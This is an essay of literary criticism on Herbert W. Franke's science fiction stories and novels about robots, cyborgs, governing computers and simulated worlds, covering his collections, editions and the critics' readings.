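# Herbert W. Franke's short stories about robots, computers and thinking machines

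## Franke, his story collections and the story as thought experiment

Herbert W. Franke (1927–2022) was an Austrian physicist, computer artist and science fiction writer. He published some twenty novels and several volumes of short stories, and in the stories he repeatedly returned to robots, computers and artificial minds. He earned his doctorate in Vienna in 1950 with a thesis on electron optics, worked for Siemens in Erlangen until 1957, and then made his living as a freelance writer on science and technology. From 1973 to 1997 he lectured at the University of Munich on "cybernetic aesthetics", and later on computer graphics and computer art. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Franke applied it to art by treating an audience as an information-processing system that can take in only so much at a time.

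Franke wrote about thinking machines as a science journalist before he wrote stories about them. Ralf Bülow describes two of these early books in the yearbook *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2023*, edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2023). The first, from 1957, is about art and scientific photography, but near the end Franke imagines a few dozen civil servants who spend their days reading the output of a computer programmed to write texts. Two years later the mathematician Theo Lutz wrote a poetry program for a computer in Stuttgart. Franke's second book, from 1959, has chapters called "Invasion of the Automata" and "Thinking Machines". Bülow counts it among Franke's weakest works and finds little in the chapter on thinking machines beyond the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave the field its name. The passage about the civil servants is closer to Franke's later stories,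 because it makes one assumption about a machine and then works out what people would have to do all day as a result.

### How *Der grüne Komet* came about

Franke's first book of fiction, *Der grüne Komet* ("The Green Comet", 1960), replaced a cancelled volume in a new science fiction series, according to the description of the e-book edition at Storytel (2025) by the foundation that looks after his work. The Munich publisher Wilhelm Goldmann had hired Franke as scientific adviser for the series and had already announced that it would start with eight volumes. When one of them fell through over legal problems, Goldmann offered Franke the empty place. Time was short, and Franke had little more than half a dozen very short stories, some of which had appeared in the Viennese magazine *Neue Wege*.

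In a 2017 birthday article excerpted on the foundation's website, art meets science, the critic Dietmar Dath wrote that the finished book contained "a good three dozen short stories". If both figures are right, Franke wrote about thirty of them to fill the gap. The early editions run to 183 pages, so the average story takes up about five. Franke's German readers know this form as the *Superkurzgeschichte*, or super-short story, a few pages built on one idea. It became something of a trademark. A reviewer in *Welt am Sonntag* wrote in June 1960 that almost every story held more ideas than a whole book by Isaac Asimov. That is generous, but it shows that contemporaries saw the ideas as the book's strength.

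Franke's stories covered a wide range of subjects from the start, and in 1960 machines were one theme among several. Campoamor Stursberg, in *Entre dos bloques ideológicos*, lists space travel and colonisation, the search for alien life, the mental effects of isolation on astronauts, the manipulation of individuals, the inability to tell what is real, and the fear of subjection to the machine.

The text of the book changed between editions. Goldmann reissued it unabridged as a paperback in 1964, according to the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Der grüne Komet*. Franke revised it for a 203-page edition in 1982, according to the copyright page cited in Author Wars' *Der grüne Komet*. Suhrkamp published another revised edition in 1989, edited by Franz Rottensteiner, and the small press p.machinery published the book in November 2015 as volume 1 of Franke's collected science fiction. Anyone who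 quotes one of these stories as a document of 1960 therefore needs to check which edition the text comes from.

### The later collections

The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Franke, Herbert W* gives this sequence of story collections, leaving aside a 1982 volume of radio plays:

| Year | Collection | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | *Der grüne Komet* ("The Green Comet") | Goldmann, Munich |
| 1964 | *Fahrt zum Licht* ("Journey to Light") | Sansyusya, Tokyo |
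| 1972 | *Einsteins Erben* ("Einstein's Heirs") | Insel, Frankfurt |
| 1977 | *Zarathustra kehrt zurück* ("Zarathustra Returns") | Suhrkamp, Frankfurt |
| 1978 | *Ein Kyborg namens Joe* ("A Cyborg Named Joe") | Neues Leben, East Berlin |
| 1981 | *Paradies 3000* ("Paradise 3000") | Suhrkamp, Frankfurt |
| 1986 | *Der Atem der Sonne* ("The Sun's Breath") | Suhrkamp, Frankfurt |
| 1990 | *Spiegel der Gedanken* ("Mirror of Thought") | Suhrkamp, Frankfurt |
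| 2007 | *Die Zukunftsmaschine* ("The Future Machine") | Phantastische Bibliothek, Wetzlar |

Not all of these volumes contained new work. The East Berlin volume took its title from a story in *Einsteins Erben*, and Author Wars' *Rausch* shows that it also reprinted at least one piece, "Rausch", from *Der grüne Komet*. The volume is evidence that Franke had readers on both sides of the German border, but it is less useful for showing what he was thinking about in 1978.

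*Einsteins Erben* is the most important collection for the machine stories. BookBrainz lists its fourteen titles, two of which plainly point to artificial beings or their programming: "Programm ETHIC" and "Ein Kyborg namens Joe". *Kyborg* is Franke's spelling of cyborg, a living body or brain joined to machinery. "Die Koordinatorin" ("The Coordinator", with a feminine ending) and "Zentrale der Welt" ("Control Centre of the World") might refer to machines or to people. The other ten titles, including "Waffenhandel" ("Arms Trade"), "Mutation", "Asyl" ("Asylum") and "Warum schießt du nicht auf Peggy?" ("Why Don't You Shoot at Peggy?"), don't show whether the stories involve machines.

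Titles are a poor guide to which of Franke's stories involve machines. His story about a man's fear of robots, meaning machines that act on their own in the physical world whether or not they look human, is called "Psychotherapie" in German, and only the English title mentions robots. The literary scholar Hans Esselborn claims in *Literary Pioneer Herbert W. Franke* that the computer plays a role in practically all of Franke's texts. That is a strong claim, and at least one story below tests it, but it is a good reason not to count his machine stories from a table of contents.

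The fourteen stories fill 165 pages in the Suhrkamp paperback, or nearly twelve pages each. Page sizes differ between publishers, so the comparison with 1960 is rough, but by 1972 Franke was spending perhaps twice as many pages on an idea.

### What exists in English

Readers without German have eight stories, going by the list in Translated SF's *Herbert Werner Franke*. Five are early, with original dates of 1958 or 1960:

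- "The Man Who Feared Robots", in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, for September 1963
- "The Building", in the same magazine in June 1998
- "Thought Control", "Meteorites" and "Welcome Home", in the anthology *The Black Mirror and Other Stories* (2008)

The later three are "Slum" (1973), "Paradise 3000" (1976) and "Breath of the Sun" (2001). Three novels also came out in English in the 1970s: *The Orchid Cage*, *The Mind Net* and *Zone Null*.

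The selection of eight stories is lopsided. It omits "Programm ETHIC" and the cyborg story, and only "Slum" comes from *Einsteins Erben*. The collected edition exists only in German, though art meets science's *The Edition Herbert W. Franke and Science Fiction Works* announces that translations are under way.

### One assumption, worked through

A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to find out what follows from one assumption. Franke described science fiction in nearly these terms in an essay of 1972, the year *Einsteins Erben* appeared. In a passage that Esselborn quotes in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Franke explains that the writer builds a concrete model and works through the consequences that certain measures would have. He adds that the writer is most interested in conflicts between technology and society, and therefore in psychological and sociological effects. Ten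 years later he called the genre a prime example of "controlled fantasy", imagination that keeps its connection with reality.

Franke's use of stories as models shaped his prose, because the reader has to be able to see the model and ornament gets in the way. He held that a cool, reduced style suited his scientific and technical plots.

In art meets science's *The story teller*, Susanne Päch, who was married to Franke, describes how he worked. He dictated nearly everything, both fiction and non-fiction, because he could speak much faster than he could type. In summer he sat in a deckchair in the garden, or in the cactus house if the weather was bad, with a sheet of keywords and character names, and talked for hours, dictating even the punctuation. His plan was loose, and unplanned characters would appear halfway through. Once he forgot a name and used a placeholder, which then had to be removed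 from the manuscript by hand, page after page. He thought of himself as telling a story to a virtual listener in a parallel world.

According to Päch, Franke saw his characters less as individuals with a developed inner life than as figures who behave like models in a future setting. When someone asked him to expand on the feelings growing between two people in a manuscript, he refused, answering that the emotions were there between the lines and everyone could work them out. He wanted his sentences to be as unambiguous as possible and left the ambiguity to the reader's interpretation of the future he had laid out. Open endings are compatible with such plain language because the reader should be clear about what has happened but may be unsure what to make of it.

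Päch's account calls for some caution because she met Franke in 1979, after he had written *Der grüne Komet* and *Einsteins Erben*, and her memories are mostly of novels. He was certainly dictating in the earlier decades, since the family had around thirty reels of magnetic tape from those years before throwing them out. One story, "Geany Star" from *Der Atem der Sonne*, does survive almost complete in dictation. Päch also reports that he usually wrote only one draft and had no wish to perfect his literary works afterwards. The revised editions of *Der grüne Komet* and his revisions of three early novels in 1981 and 1982 are hard to reconcile with that. Perhaps he submitted manuscripts quickly but was more willing to change them twenty years later.

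### Is a thought experiment a story?

Franz Rottensteiner, who edited Franke's work at Suhrkamp, called Franke's stories and novels "foremost thought experiments in a pure form" in a note to *The Black Mirror*. In the same note, he complained that most German theorists of science fiction have defined the genre as thought experiments and have generally ignored its storytelling. One can make the same complaint about his description of Franke's work.

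The complaint has some force, because a definition that covers only the assumption and its consequences gives no way to tell a good story from a bad one with the same idea. It also gives writers an excuse for thin characters. The reviewer Joachim Boaz, replying to a reader who had found Rottensteiner's note, rejected the definition. He suspected that talk of science and thought experiments is mostly meant to appeal to people who doubt that science fiction has any merit.

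Esselborn would answer that Franke's work is full of action, surprising turns and devices from crime and spy fiction. That is a fair defence of the novels, but it helps less with a five-page story, which has little room for a hero and a chase. The novelist Adam Roberts offers better evidence for the shorter pieces in his review of *The Black Mirror* for Strange Horizons. He called other stories in the book stilted and dull, including some that exist mainly to display ideas, but he found Franke's three one-page pieces excellent, especially "Thought Control", and remarked that the one-page story is hard to get right. It would not be hard if only the idea counted. The skill lies in deciding what the reader learns and when, which is storytelling even when the characters have little inner life.

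### A worked example: "Expedition"

"Expedition" shows this well. This report includes it for its form, although it is not a story about machines and its only technology is some vehicles and a videoscreen. Franke published it in the magazine *X* in 1970 and again in *Einsteins Erben*. The English version, "Slum", is six pages long. The plot summary below follows the reviews that Boaz and Rachel S. Cordasco published together.

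The story opens with a commission questioning the survivors of an expedition. The chairman wants only the facts. A large screen shows a small girl playing with stuffed animals and sweets in coloured foil, which she furtively hides. Nobody explains her presence. An institute for ecological research had sent the team because the composition of the "outer air" had changed and the bacteria count had risen. Science fiction readers will assume that the team has returned from another planet, and Franke lets them believe this for a good while.

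The testimony then reveals that the place the team explored is the surface of the Earth. Govin, one of the team, mentions that people had believed the outside world dead, since no one had left the cities under the ocean for years. The team had driven out in well-stocked vehicles and found rubbish, dust and fog, and then rats. The rats were fat, which made no sense in a dead world.

The expedition then had a run of bad luck. A vehicle sank into a pool of sulphuric acid, the team detected gamma radiation near their site, a creature like a crocodile dragged one of them away, a fire broke out, and a building collapsed. They attributed each of these to natural causes. Then one of them heard crying and found a man beating a girl. The man ran off, but when the rescuer tried to help the girl, she scratched him and fought to get free. The team took her with them anyway. Ragged, disfigured people chased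 them towards their last vehicle, and one of the pursuers shot and killed a member of the expedition.

The reader can now explain the child on the screen and reconsider the accidents. If people live up there and want no visitors, the fire and the collapse may not have been accidents. Franke has changed only the hypothesis that explains the facts. The story would lose most of its effect if it started from its premise that some people fled under the sea, others stayed, and the first group forgot the second. The interrogation also gives Franke a reason to keep the speech flat and factual and leave out feelings, because the chairman has demanded this.

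Petrovski, another member of the team, concludes that the surface dwellers must descend from those who refused to emigrate. The remaining question is whether the clean cities have a duty to take them in. The story doesn't attribute its last question to any speaker, and nobody answers it: "Where did their responsibility lie? Out there? Or with those inside?"

The two reviewers interpret this question differently. Boaz reads it as a serious question about obligation, since the Earth is a single system and those who escaped into comfort cannot declare the damage somebody else's problem. Boaz finds this message, if anything, a little obvious. Cordasco thinks the story shows contempt for the people asking the question. The girl fought to stay where she was and her neighbours did all they could to drive the team off, yet the commission debates whether to share its way of life, which nobody had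 asked for. On this reading, the demand for bare facts is also ironic, because the investigators cannot see their own assumptions.

Cordasco's reading fits the details of the plot better, since Boaz's barely accounts for the girl's resistance. But the argument rests partly on the title, which Cordasco takes as a plain sign that Franke wanted readers to examine how they think about slums and the people in them. Readers of *Einsteins Erben* had no such sign, because in that book the story is titled "Expedition", the investigators' own word for what they did.

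## Robots, cyborgs and rules built into machines

Before "Slum", Franke's story "Psychotherapie", from *Der grüne Komet*, had also appeared in English under a more helpful title. Charlotte Franke-Winheller and Paul Ritchie translated it as "The Man Who Feared Robots" for *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Neither title shows whether the man has good reason to be afraid, and the bibliographies that list the story don't describe its plot, so it can't count as evidence for or against robots in Franke's work.

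It was certainly short, since *Fantasy & Science Fiction*'s own index, *Stories (by date)*, classes it as a vignette. Author Wars' *The Man Who Feared Robots* lists a reprint in the British edition of *Venture Science Fiction* in November 1965. Most of the stories in *Der grüne Komet* must have been about as short. In an interview with the critic Charlotte Kent, published a few weeks before he died, Franke said the book had 64 stories (Kent 2022, *Herbert W. Franke with Charlotte Kent*). Campoamor Stursberg counts 65. Both figures are far above Dath's "good three dozen" and reduce the average length from about five pages to less than three. By either count, Franke wrote more than fifty stories to fill Goldmann's gap.

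Other science fiction writers found robots worrying before Franke did. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the genre became more ambivalent about robots after 1945, when the atom bomb had made technology in general look suspect. Isaac Asimov published his first story about a sinister robot, "Little Lost Robot", in March 1947, and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." followed in July.

Campoamor Stursberg groups the fear of the machine in *Der grüne Komet* with the themes of classic dystopias, so the fear is more about who is in charge than about violence. Across Franke's work, Campoamor Stursberg sees impersonal regimes reducing people to automata who can't think or decide for themselves. If this is right, a person in Franke's fiction can become something like a machine without surgery.

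### Robots, androids and cyborgs

An android is a robot that looks human. Critics use the word loosely. Campoamor Stursberg, for example, applies it to the bodies in the novel *Der Orchideenkäfig*, which human users control remotely. He suggests "avatars" as the modern term, which is better because these bodies do not act on their own.

The androids in Franke's late novel *Flucht zum Mars* ("Escape to Mars", 2007) fit the definition. In Campoamor Stursberg's summary, eight people travel to Mars in the 23rd century to look for a base the Chinese built there two hundred years earlier. Androids capture them and take them to the base, though two get away. The base turns out to hold a store of palladium. The expedition's leader murders three of his companions and tries to escape with an accomplice, but the androids kill him. The four survivors must then escape both the androids and the planet.

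Campoamor Stursberg presumes that the Chinese left the androids behind to guard the palladium. On that reading, the androids are still following an instruction long after the people who gave it left, and the instruction doesn't cover visitors who came for another reason. Their behavior then requires no malice or ambitions of their own.

In a cyborg, the danger can come from the living part. Franke's novel *Das Gedankennetz* ("The Mind Net", 1961) opens with explorers who find several preserved brains in an old laboratory on a strange planet. They use a computer to revive the minds in them, and realise too late that the awakened mind has taken control of everything and is imposing itself on them. A brain joined to a computer is a cyborg in the broad sense, though Franke might not have used the word in 1961. The will to dominate comes from the brain, which acts through the computer.

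Franke used the word *Kyborg* in the title of "Ein Kyborg namens Joe", a story from *Einsteins Erben*. The East Berlin paperback named after the story cost 1.80 East German marks, according to Author Wars' *Ein Kyborg namens Joe*. As with "Psychotherapie", the catalogues give the story's publication history but not its plot. Two years before *Einsteins Erben*, Franke had explained in print what he took a *Kyborg* to be and how its makers should control it.

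### The articles of 1970

Art Meets Science's *Herbert W. Franke’s Space Cyborg*, a post by Susanne Päch, gives the history of these articles. The first was a chapter in a book in which scientists discussed the theories of Erich von Däniken, the Swiss author who claimed that people in antiquity had taken visiting astronauts from other worlds for gods. In the same year, Franke wrote pieces for the popular weekly *Quick* and the technology magazine *hobby*, where the headline was "Zeitgenosse von morgen: Der künstliche Mensch" ("Tomorrow's Contemporary: The Artificial Human"). After an English version came out in a science fiction fan magazine, *Fanorama international*, an American wrote to Franke to ask whether his Kyborg was for sale.

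*Kyborg* was short for *kybernetischer Organismus* (cybernetic organism). At the time, Franke was studying the evolution of human perception and the sense organs for his theory of art. That may be why he could calmly discuss the human body as one design among several, with strengths and weaknesses that depend on where it has to live.

His case for building rules into such a being goes roughly like this:

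1. Thinking is a creative and purposeful process for solving problems.
2. Computers already perform many very complicated thinking tasks.
3. So thinking is no longer what sets human beings apart.
4. A being that can solve problems still needs something to steer it. Emotions do part of this work in people, and a cyborg should have a controlled equivalent.
5. Some of the ways in which such a being could solve its problems would be unacceptable.
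6. Its makers must therefore give it an ethical programme, which in cybernetic terms means blocks against certain types of behaviour.

Franke says outright that thinking is problem solving, that computers do a good deal of it, and that the being needs controlled emotions and blocks. The reasons in steps 4 and 5 are a reconstruction, but his argument needs something like them, because otherwise the blocks would serve no purpose.

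The argument depends mostly on the definition in step 1, which describes thinking by what it achieves and leaves out awareness, understanding and anything else that might go on inside the thinker. Someone who believes that thinking requires awareness will reject the argument, and the articles offer little to change that person's mind. The word "creative" also looks like a problem for Franke. A computer of 1970 working through a long calculation was certainly purposeful, but it was following instructions, and many people would have denied that it created anything.

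In a 2022 interview with Kent, Franke raised the question of whether a machine can become an artist and answered yes. His answer fits his theory of art, which starts from the audience. According to this theory, a work keeps its effect beyond the first encounter if it has several levels of meaning, each suited to what people can perceive, so that they find something new when they return. This condition doesn't depend on the artist's inner life, so a machine whose pictures met it would have made art, just as a machine that solves problems is thinking.

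In the same interview, Franke said that the ability to imagine something that isn't real distinguishes humans "from all other biological existences on this earth". This compares humans with animals but not with machines.

So for Franke, neither thinking nor art separates people from machines, which is why the case for an ethical programme is strong. If thinking is only solving problems, a better thinker will not automatically be kinder. Suppose a cyborg commands a ship that is running out of air. Killing half the passengers would solve the problem, and a more capable cyborg would find that solution sooner. The ability to solve problems gives it no reason to reject that solution. People can draw such reasons from feelings, upbringing and law, but a constructed being has only what its makers put in.

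### Where the blocks fall short

Blocks rule out certain actions but don't give a machine any reason to help, and Asimov had already shown in "Little Lost Robot" why that matters. His robots normally may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. In the story, engineers have removed the second part of this law from a few robots, because the machines kept dragging staff away from small doses of radiation. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that one of these robots could let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was fast enough to catch the weight before it hurt him. The robot could then decide not to catch it without breaking any rule.

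The part of the law that remains in that story is a block in exactly Franke's sense. Adding a duty to protect people doesn't make robots safe either. Williamson's robots in "With Folded Hands ..." have such a duty, and they carry it out so thoroughly that they allow people to do almost nothing. Franke's formula of 1970 is too brief to show which of these failures he would rather have risked. His call for controlled emotions might be an attempt to avoid both, since emotions can prompt action as well as restrain it, but he doesn't develop the point.

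Franke told Kent that technologies are value-neutral to begin with, and when she objected that much now suggests otherwise, he replied that it is humans who abuse them. An ethical programme is also a technology, and the method that stops a cyborg from killing could stop it from refusing an order to kill. Blocks keep a being within the limits its makers choose, so the programme deserves to be called ethical only if they choose well.

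The title of "Programm ETHIC", a story in the same collection as the cyborg story, doesn't show whether the programme belongs to a machine or whether it works. The title alone is therefore not enough to read the story as a trial of the 1970 proposal.

In his chapter for the von Däniken book, Franke argues that an ordinary human body is poorly suited to the distances and conditions of space, and that a cyborg could be far better adapted to them. Any other species at about our level of development would face the same problem and would need to breed creatures for the journey or build cyborgs. Ethical concerns like ours might not have held them back. Franke concludes that if a spaceship ever arrives, its occupants will probably not look like the life on their home planet. They are more likely to be robots, converted creatures or cyborgs.

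This is awkward for von Däniken, who took humanlike figures in ancient art for portraits of the visitors. It is also awkward for Franke's proposal, though less directly than it first appears. The scruples he has in mind are about making such beings, and a species without them could still install blocks in what it made. But he has conceded that ethical concerns vary between communities. A cyborg from elsewhere might have a complete and reliable ethical programme that did not protect human beings, because those who wrote it had never heard of them.

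### Was Franke against transhumanism?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. Campoamor Stursberg writes that Franke always firmly opposed it. This is surprising because Franke had explained in two magazines and a book how to combine a person with a machine.

Campoamor Stursberg gives a weak reason for thinking that Franke opposed transhumanism, which is that Franke never gave up the conviction that a work of art, however algorithmic, is in the end a product of the human mind. Even if Franke believed this about art, he could still have favored altering people. An artist can insist that every picture has a human origin and still want technology to improve his eyesight. Franke's statements to Kent also count against the argument. He said that he had tried to see machines as a partner of the artist and not only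 as a tool, and that every machine has "a creative potential on its own". He seems to have held similar views early on, since he also recalled telling a newspaper in 1959 that automata and machines would dominate the graphic methods of the future.

The novels support Campoamor Stursberg's view better than his own argument does. *Zone Null* came out in 1970, the same year as the cyborg articles. In his summary, the inhabitants of the zone live in idle comfort while their scientists carry out grotesque experiments, mostly genetic, to create new attractions for them. In *Der Elfenbeinturm* ("The Ivory Tower", 1965), an alien civilisation offers a group of defeated rebels the freedom they have been looking for, but in return they have to give up their bodies and their memories. Campoamor Stursberg considers that a lot to give up. A committed transhumanist might see losing the body as a benefit,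 though probably not losing the memories.

Such plots may not show what Franke thought of the technology. He told Kent that he always based his stories on real dangers of present-day society and exaggerated them, and this method will produce alarming cyborgs and geneticists whatever his opinion. In the articles, Franke may have been working out what space travel would require without recommending that anyone do it, since Päch's subtitle describes the Kyborg as a thought experiment.

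Still, "firm opponent" seems too strong. Esselborn finds that Franke shows technology as ambivalent. Its uses range from perfected surveillance to artificial minds that become humanity's antagonists, but the same technology can also help change a society if people use it well. This fits the contrast between the two works of 1970. The scientists of *Zone Null* alter living things to keep a bored population amused, whereas the Kyborg has a job that an unaltered human would do badly. Franke seems to have objected only to the first, while a principled opponent of transhumanism would have had to object to both.

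## Computers that run societies, in the stories and the novels

Franke's novels about computers mix several distinct ideas. A governing computer is a central machine that runs a society by allocating goods, keeping records or making decisions. Dependence means that people can no longer manage without their machines, usually because nobody understands them well enough to repair or replace them. A simulated reality is an artificial world that a person cannot tell from the real one. Each can exist without the others. A city with no governing computer can still depend on old pumps that no one knows how to mend. A governing computer's engineers may understand it fully, and a human doctor could put a patient into a simulation.

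Fear of the machine and doubts about what is real were already themes of *Der grüne Komet*, and Campoamor Stursberg traces some of its stories back to 1953. The later stories with the most promising titles are harder to use, because catalogues give their printing history but not their plots. These are "Einsteins Erben", "Die Koordinatorin" and "Asyl", which came out in the 1972 collection, and "Computerland", which Author Wars dates to 1984.

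The computer magazine *c't* reprinted "Computerland" in 1988, and Author Wars' *Asyl* lists a 75-page booklet from Klett, a schoolbook publisher, that pairs the story with one called "Logik". These reprints show which readers editors had in mind, but not whether a computer governs anybody in either story. Better evidence of computers running societies in Franke's short forms is "Expedition", the story about the investigators from the undersea cities, and his 1957 joke about the computer and its civil servants.

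### Omnivac and the citizen files

Franke's clearest example of a computer that governs is Omnivac, in *Der Elfenbeinturm* (1965). It governs an overpopulated society whose automated system meets everyone's basic needs and relieves them of all responsibility. A group of idealists and adventurers rebels against it and fails. In Campoamor Stursberg's account, the population is too dependent to follow them, and the group relies on blind obedience, which stifles its members' initiative. Victory would only have replaced the computers with human dictators, who could not have made people better off or more free.

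After the revolt, the rebels escape into space, where infighting kills them one after another. The few survivors find a deserted planet and try to start a new society, but there are too few of them to sustain it. The aliens offer them freedom without bodies or memories only after this attempt fails. Omnivac has been absent for some time by then, so it can't fully explain their failure. Campoamor Stursberg concludes that Franke blames overpopulation for the loss of personal identity. This fits the first half of the book much better than the second, in which there are too few people.

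In *Ypsilon Minus* (1976), the state sorts its citizens into classes, from A for the elite down to Y-minus. Nobody seems to know what Y-minus means, but everybody associates it with annihilation. Benedikt Erman works in the computer centre, where he checks and updates the classification files that the central computer sends him. One day it sends him his own file, and he finds that three years of his life are missing from it. He discovers by illegal means that he once organised a resistance group whose leaders the state caught and "reprogrammed". He hunts for lost documents that describe the structure of the whole computer system and would allow anyone who had them to dismantle it. During the search, his skill as a programmer gradually comes back to him.

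The gap in the file is a nice touch, because the censors made a mistake by leaving it. If they had filled it with three invented years of dull office work, Erman would have learned nothing.

Erman, like the civil servants in the 1957 passage, processes what a computer has produced. Ralf Bülow describes the earlier passage as an amusing vision, but the idea becomes sinister when the texts are about people and decide what happens to them. The two works are nineteen years apart, and nobody has shown that Franke had the earlier passage in mind.

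It is less clear who is in charge in these books, and Esselborn has described it in two ways. In his essay for the Franke foundation, he writes of rule by "overpowering and infallible giant computers", citing Omnivac as his example and *Zone Null* and *Ypsilon Minus* as similar cases. In his tribute in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, he writes that anonymous rulers govern the same three societies with the help of giant computers. The difference matters for a revolt. If people rule through the machine, rebels who capture it can use it differently, but if the machine itself rules, there is nobody to replace. In *Ypsilon Minus*, people seem to rule through the machine, since Franke inserts the authorities' decrees into the text and a rebel with the right documents could dismantle the system. *Der Elfenbeinturm* looks more like rule by the machine itself.

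The critics also disagree about two novels of the 1980s, *Schule für Übermenschen* and *Die Kälte des Weltraums*. Campoamor Stursberg says their heroes fight a "digital antagonist", whereas Esselborn lists both novels under personal dictatorship. *Flucht zum Mars* is a clearer case, because an artificial intelligence called Barbie Brain runs the Earth. The novel's expedition to Mars is staffed mostly by citizens whom the regime considers unreliable, and it is also a live television show. Campoamor Stursberg calls this society dictatorial and Esselborn calls it caring paternalism, though it could be both.

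### People who can't manage without the machines

The inhabitants of *Zone Null* (1970) are comfortable and idle, and it takes no secret police to keep them that way. Centuries after a nuclear war between two superpowers, one of them sends an expedition to see whether it can annex the other's territory. The unnamed hero gets into one of the sealed buildings there, and the residents receive him kindly. He begins to doubt that technology can be the final purpose of human development. He is the only member of the expedition to return, and his superiors lock him up because he knows too much. He escapes, while his own side prepares to annex the zone for its technology. The SF Encyclopedia sees the book as a questioning of what a society is for, with the two sides' values intermingled. That seems right, since the people of the zone are helpless but the state outside has nothing better to offer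 them.

Franke's "Expedition" appeared in the same year as the novel and has a similar outline. In both, a team enters a region that its own side had thought dead or deserted, finds people living there, and has to answer to its own authorities afterwards. But in the story the explorers are the comfortable people, while in the novel the people they find are. The story also leaves out the novel's automated supply system, so it explores how thoroughly one society can forget another, and dependence on machines plays no part in the plot.

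*Der Orchideenkäfig* (1961) gives Franke's most careful reason for distrusting machines that look after people. Human visitors to a distant planet encounter an automatic system left behind by its vanished inhabitants. The system doesn't stop them at first, and they do a good deal of damage. In an afterword quoted in art meets science's *"The Orchid Cage" at Springer*, Esselborn explains that the machines had no data showing that the visitors were dangerous, and that their programme made no provision for intervening on the surface. The machines learn only from what has happened, and their programme can change only after the event.

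Such a system protects people only against kinds of danger that have already occurred. This may be enough for a long time, because a small accident provides the data needed to handle the next one like it. The system fails when a new kind of danger is disastrous the first time it occurs. People might survive that if they had kept some ability to look after themselves, but they would not if they had handed everything over to the system.

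Esselborn sees this as a flaw in automation itself, one that only imagination can make up for. The plot supports a narrower claim, that the flaw lies in machines that cannot work out what might happen. In *Das Gedankennetz*, published in the same year, Franke described a machine that makes up situations to see how someone will react. A caretaker with that ability could have simulated the arrival of hostile visitors before any came.

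"The Machine", as the stage version of the novel calls it, eventually puts the visitors on trial for what they have done and sentences them to death. The sentence hardly troubles them, because only their duplicates will die.

In *Endzeit* (1985), according to the publisher's description on BookBeat, science has long since become a game for computers and technology runs out of sight. The hero, a government librarian, notices signs of a great upheaval but can't work out what they mean. Of all these settings, this one comes closest to a society that depends on machines its people no longer understand.

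Dependence in Franke's work doesn't always involve a computer, though. *Die Glasfalle* (1962) is about Phil Abersen, a soldier whose commander keeps the troops obedient with drugs. Abersen weans himself off them and plans to kill the commander. When he has the chance he can't do it, because he is convinced that life without a leader is impossible. The people in *Der Elfenbeinturm* depend on Omnivac in much the same way, which suggests that Franke was interested in the habit of relying on something, and that a computer was one of several ways people could acquire it.

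### Worlds that people cannot check

The episode about revived brains that opens *Das Gedankennetz* (1961) is the first of several that seem unrelated. In another, explorers study branching structures in a whitish ocean and recognise signs of an alien intelligence. In a third, a deposed dictator tries to flee his planet with a loyal assistant. About halfway through, Franke explains these episodes. A court of lawyers and psychiatrists is examining Eric Frost, whose loyalty to the state is in doubt. The court has connected him to the "thought net", a system that produces artificial worlds in his brain and analyses how he behaves in them.

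As a test of loyalty, this has an advantage over questioning, because Frost would know what to say to a court but can't pretend if he doesn't know he is being examined. He fails, and the court orders an operation to correct him. A woman on the psychiatric staff helps him escape into the sewers, where the state has no control and a violent band of misfits lives by the rule of survival. The escape turns out to be another projection, this time testing the woman, who had shown signs of nonconformity. After that, both the reader and the characters lose track of what is real. At the end, Franke reveals that the brains from the opening chapter belong to Frost and the woman.

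That ending changes how the opening reads. If the awakened mind belongs to people whom a state tested, tricked and condemned, it may be taking over the explorers' equipment in another attempt to escape. On a first reading, it seems simply to want power.

*Der Orchideenkäfig* seems at first to be about the same thing, since its explorers are also connected to a computer and find themselves in deceptive surroundings. They belong to competing teams for whom searching for extinct civilisations has become a sport. At the centre of a ruined city they find a hologram of a medieval town, which hides an enormous control centre. Team members kill one another and reappear shortly afterwards, which lets the reader guess that their bodies are remote-controlled. Campoamor Stursberg treats this as an early and accurate vision of virtual reality.

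That description is accurate in some respects, but the planet in *Der Orchideenkäfig* is real. The players are present there through artificial bodies and the damage they do is permanent, so a trial makes sense. Nobody could reasonably try Frost for what he does in the thought net, though the court does more or less that. The danger in *Der Orchideenkäfig* is that people who experience a real place as a game will treat it like one. Campoamor Stursberg adds another danger, that users end up unable to distinguish who they are from the identities the system gives them.

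In *Sirius Transit* (1979), Barry Griffin travels to Santa Monica to ask his brother for a job. The brother is president of Sirius Transit, a company with a monopoly on settling a newly discovered planet, whose unspoiled nature attracts people sick of an overbuilt Earth. He refuses to see Barry or give him passage to the planet. Barry grows suspicious, investigates and finds that the promised paradise is a trap. The discovery leaves him lost in a system of perfect illusions, where real events, digital projections and tampering with his mind have become indistinguishable.

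Esselborn sees a political development behind such plots. Franke was a teenager under the Nazis and served in their labour service and armed forces. After the war he watched West German prosperity replace dictatorship, and in his fiction rulers learn to keep order with consumer goods and entertainment, where earlier rulers needed surveillance and terror. This is a convincing account of what interested Franke, but the novels don't show it as a sequence, since the court in *Das Gedankennetz* and the bored sportsmen of *Der Orchideenkäfig* both date from 1961.

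### Did the stories rehearse the novels?

Franke could have tried out ideas in the stories of *Der grüne Komet* and then built novels on them, since that collection came out before any of the novels. The stories in *Einsteins Erben* could have drawn on earlier novels as easily as prepared for later ones. It appeared seven years after the Omnivac novel and two years after *Zone Null*, but before *Ypsilon Minus* and *Sirius Transit*.

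Even these dates are rough. A collection gives only the latest possible date for a story, and "Expedition" had been in print for two years before *Einsteins Erben*. Franke also revised the early novels in 1981 and 1982, so he could have introduced a parallel between a 1972 story and a 1982 paperback during the revision.

In one well-documented case, a story collection and a novel by Franke share an idea, which he called the P-principle. According to this theory, the universe behaves like the product of a vast number of tiny computers working in parallel. It acts as though someone had programmed it to produce complex systems, which can form only somewhere between complete order and chaos. In Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Esselborn finds this idea in the novel *Zentrum der Milchstraße* and in stories from *Spiegel der Gedanken*. Both books came out in 1990, so the dates don't show whether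 Franke tried the idea in one before the other. His non-fiction account followed in 1995.

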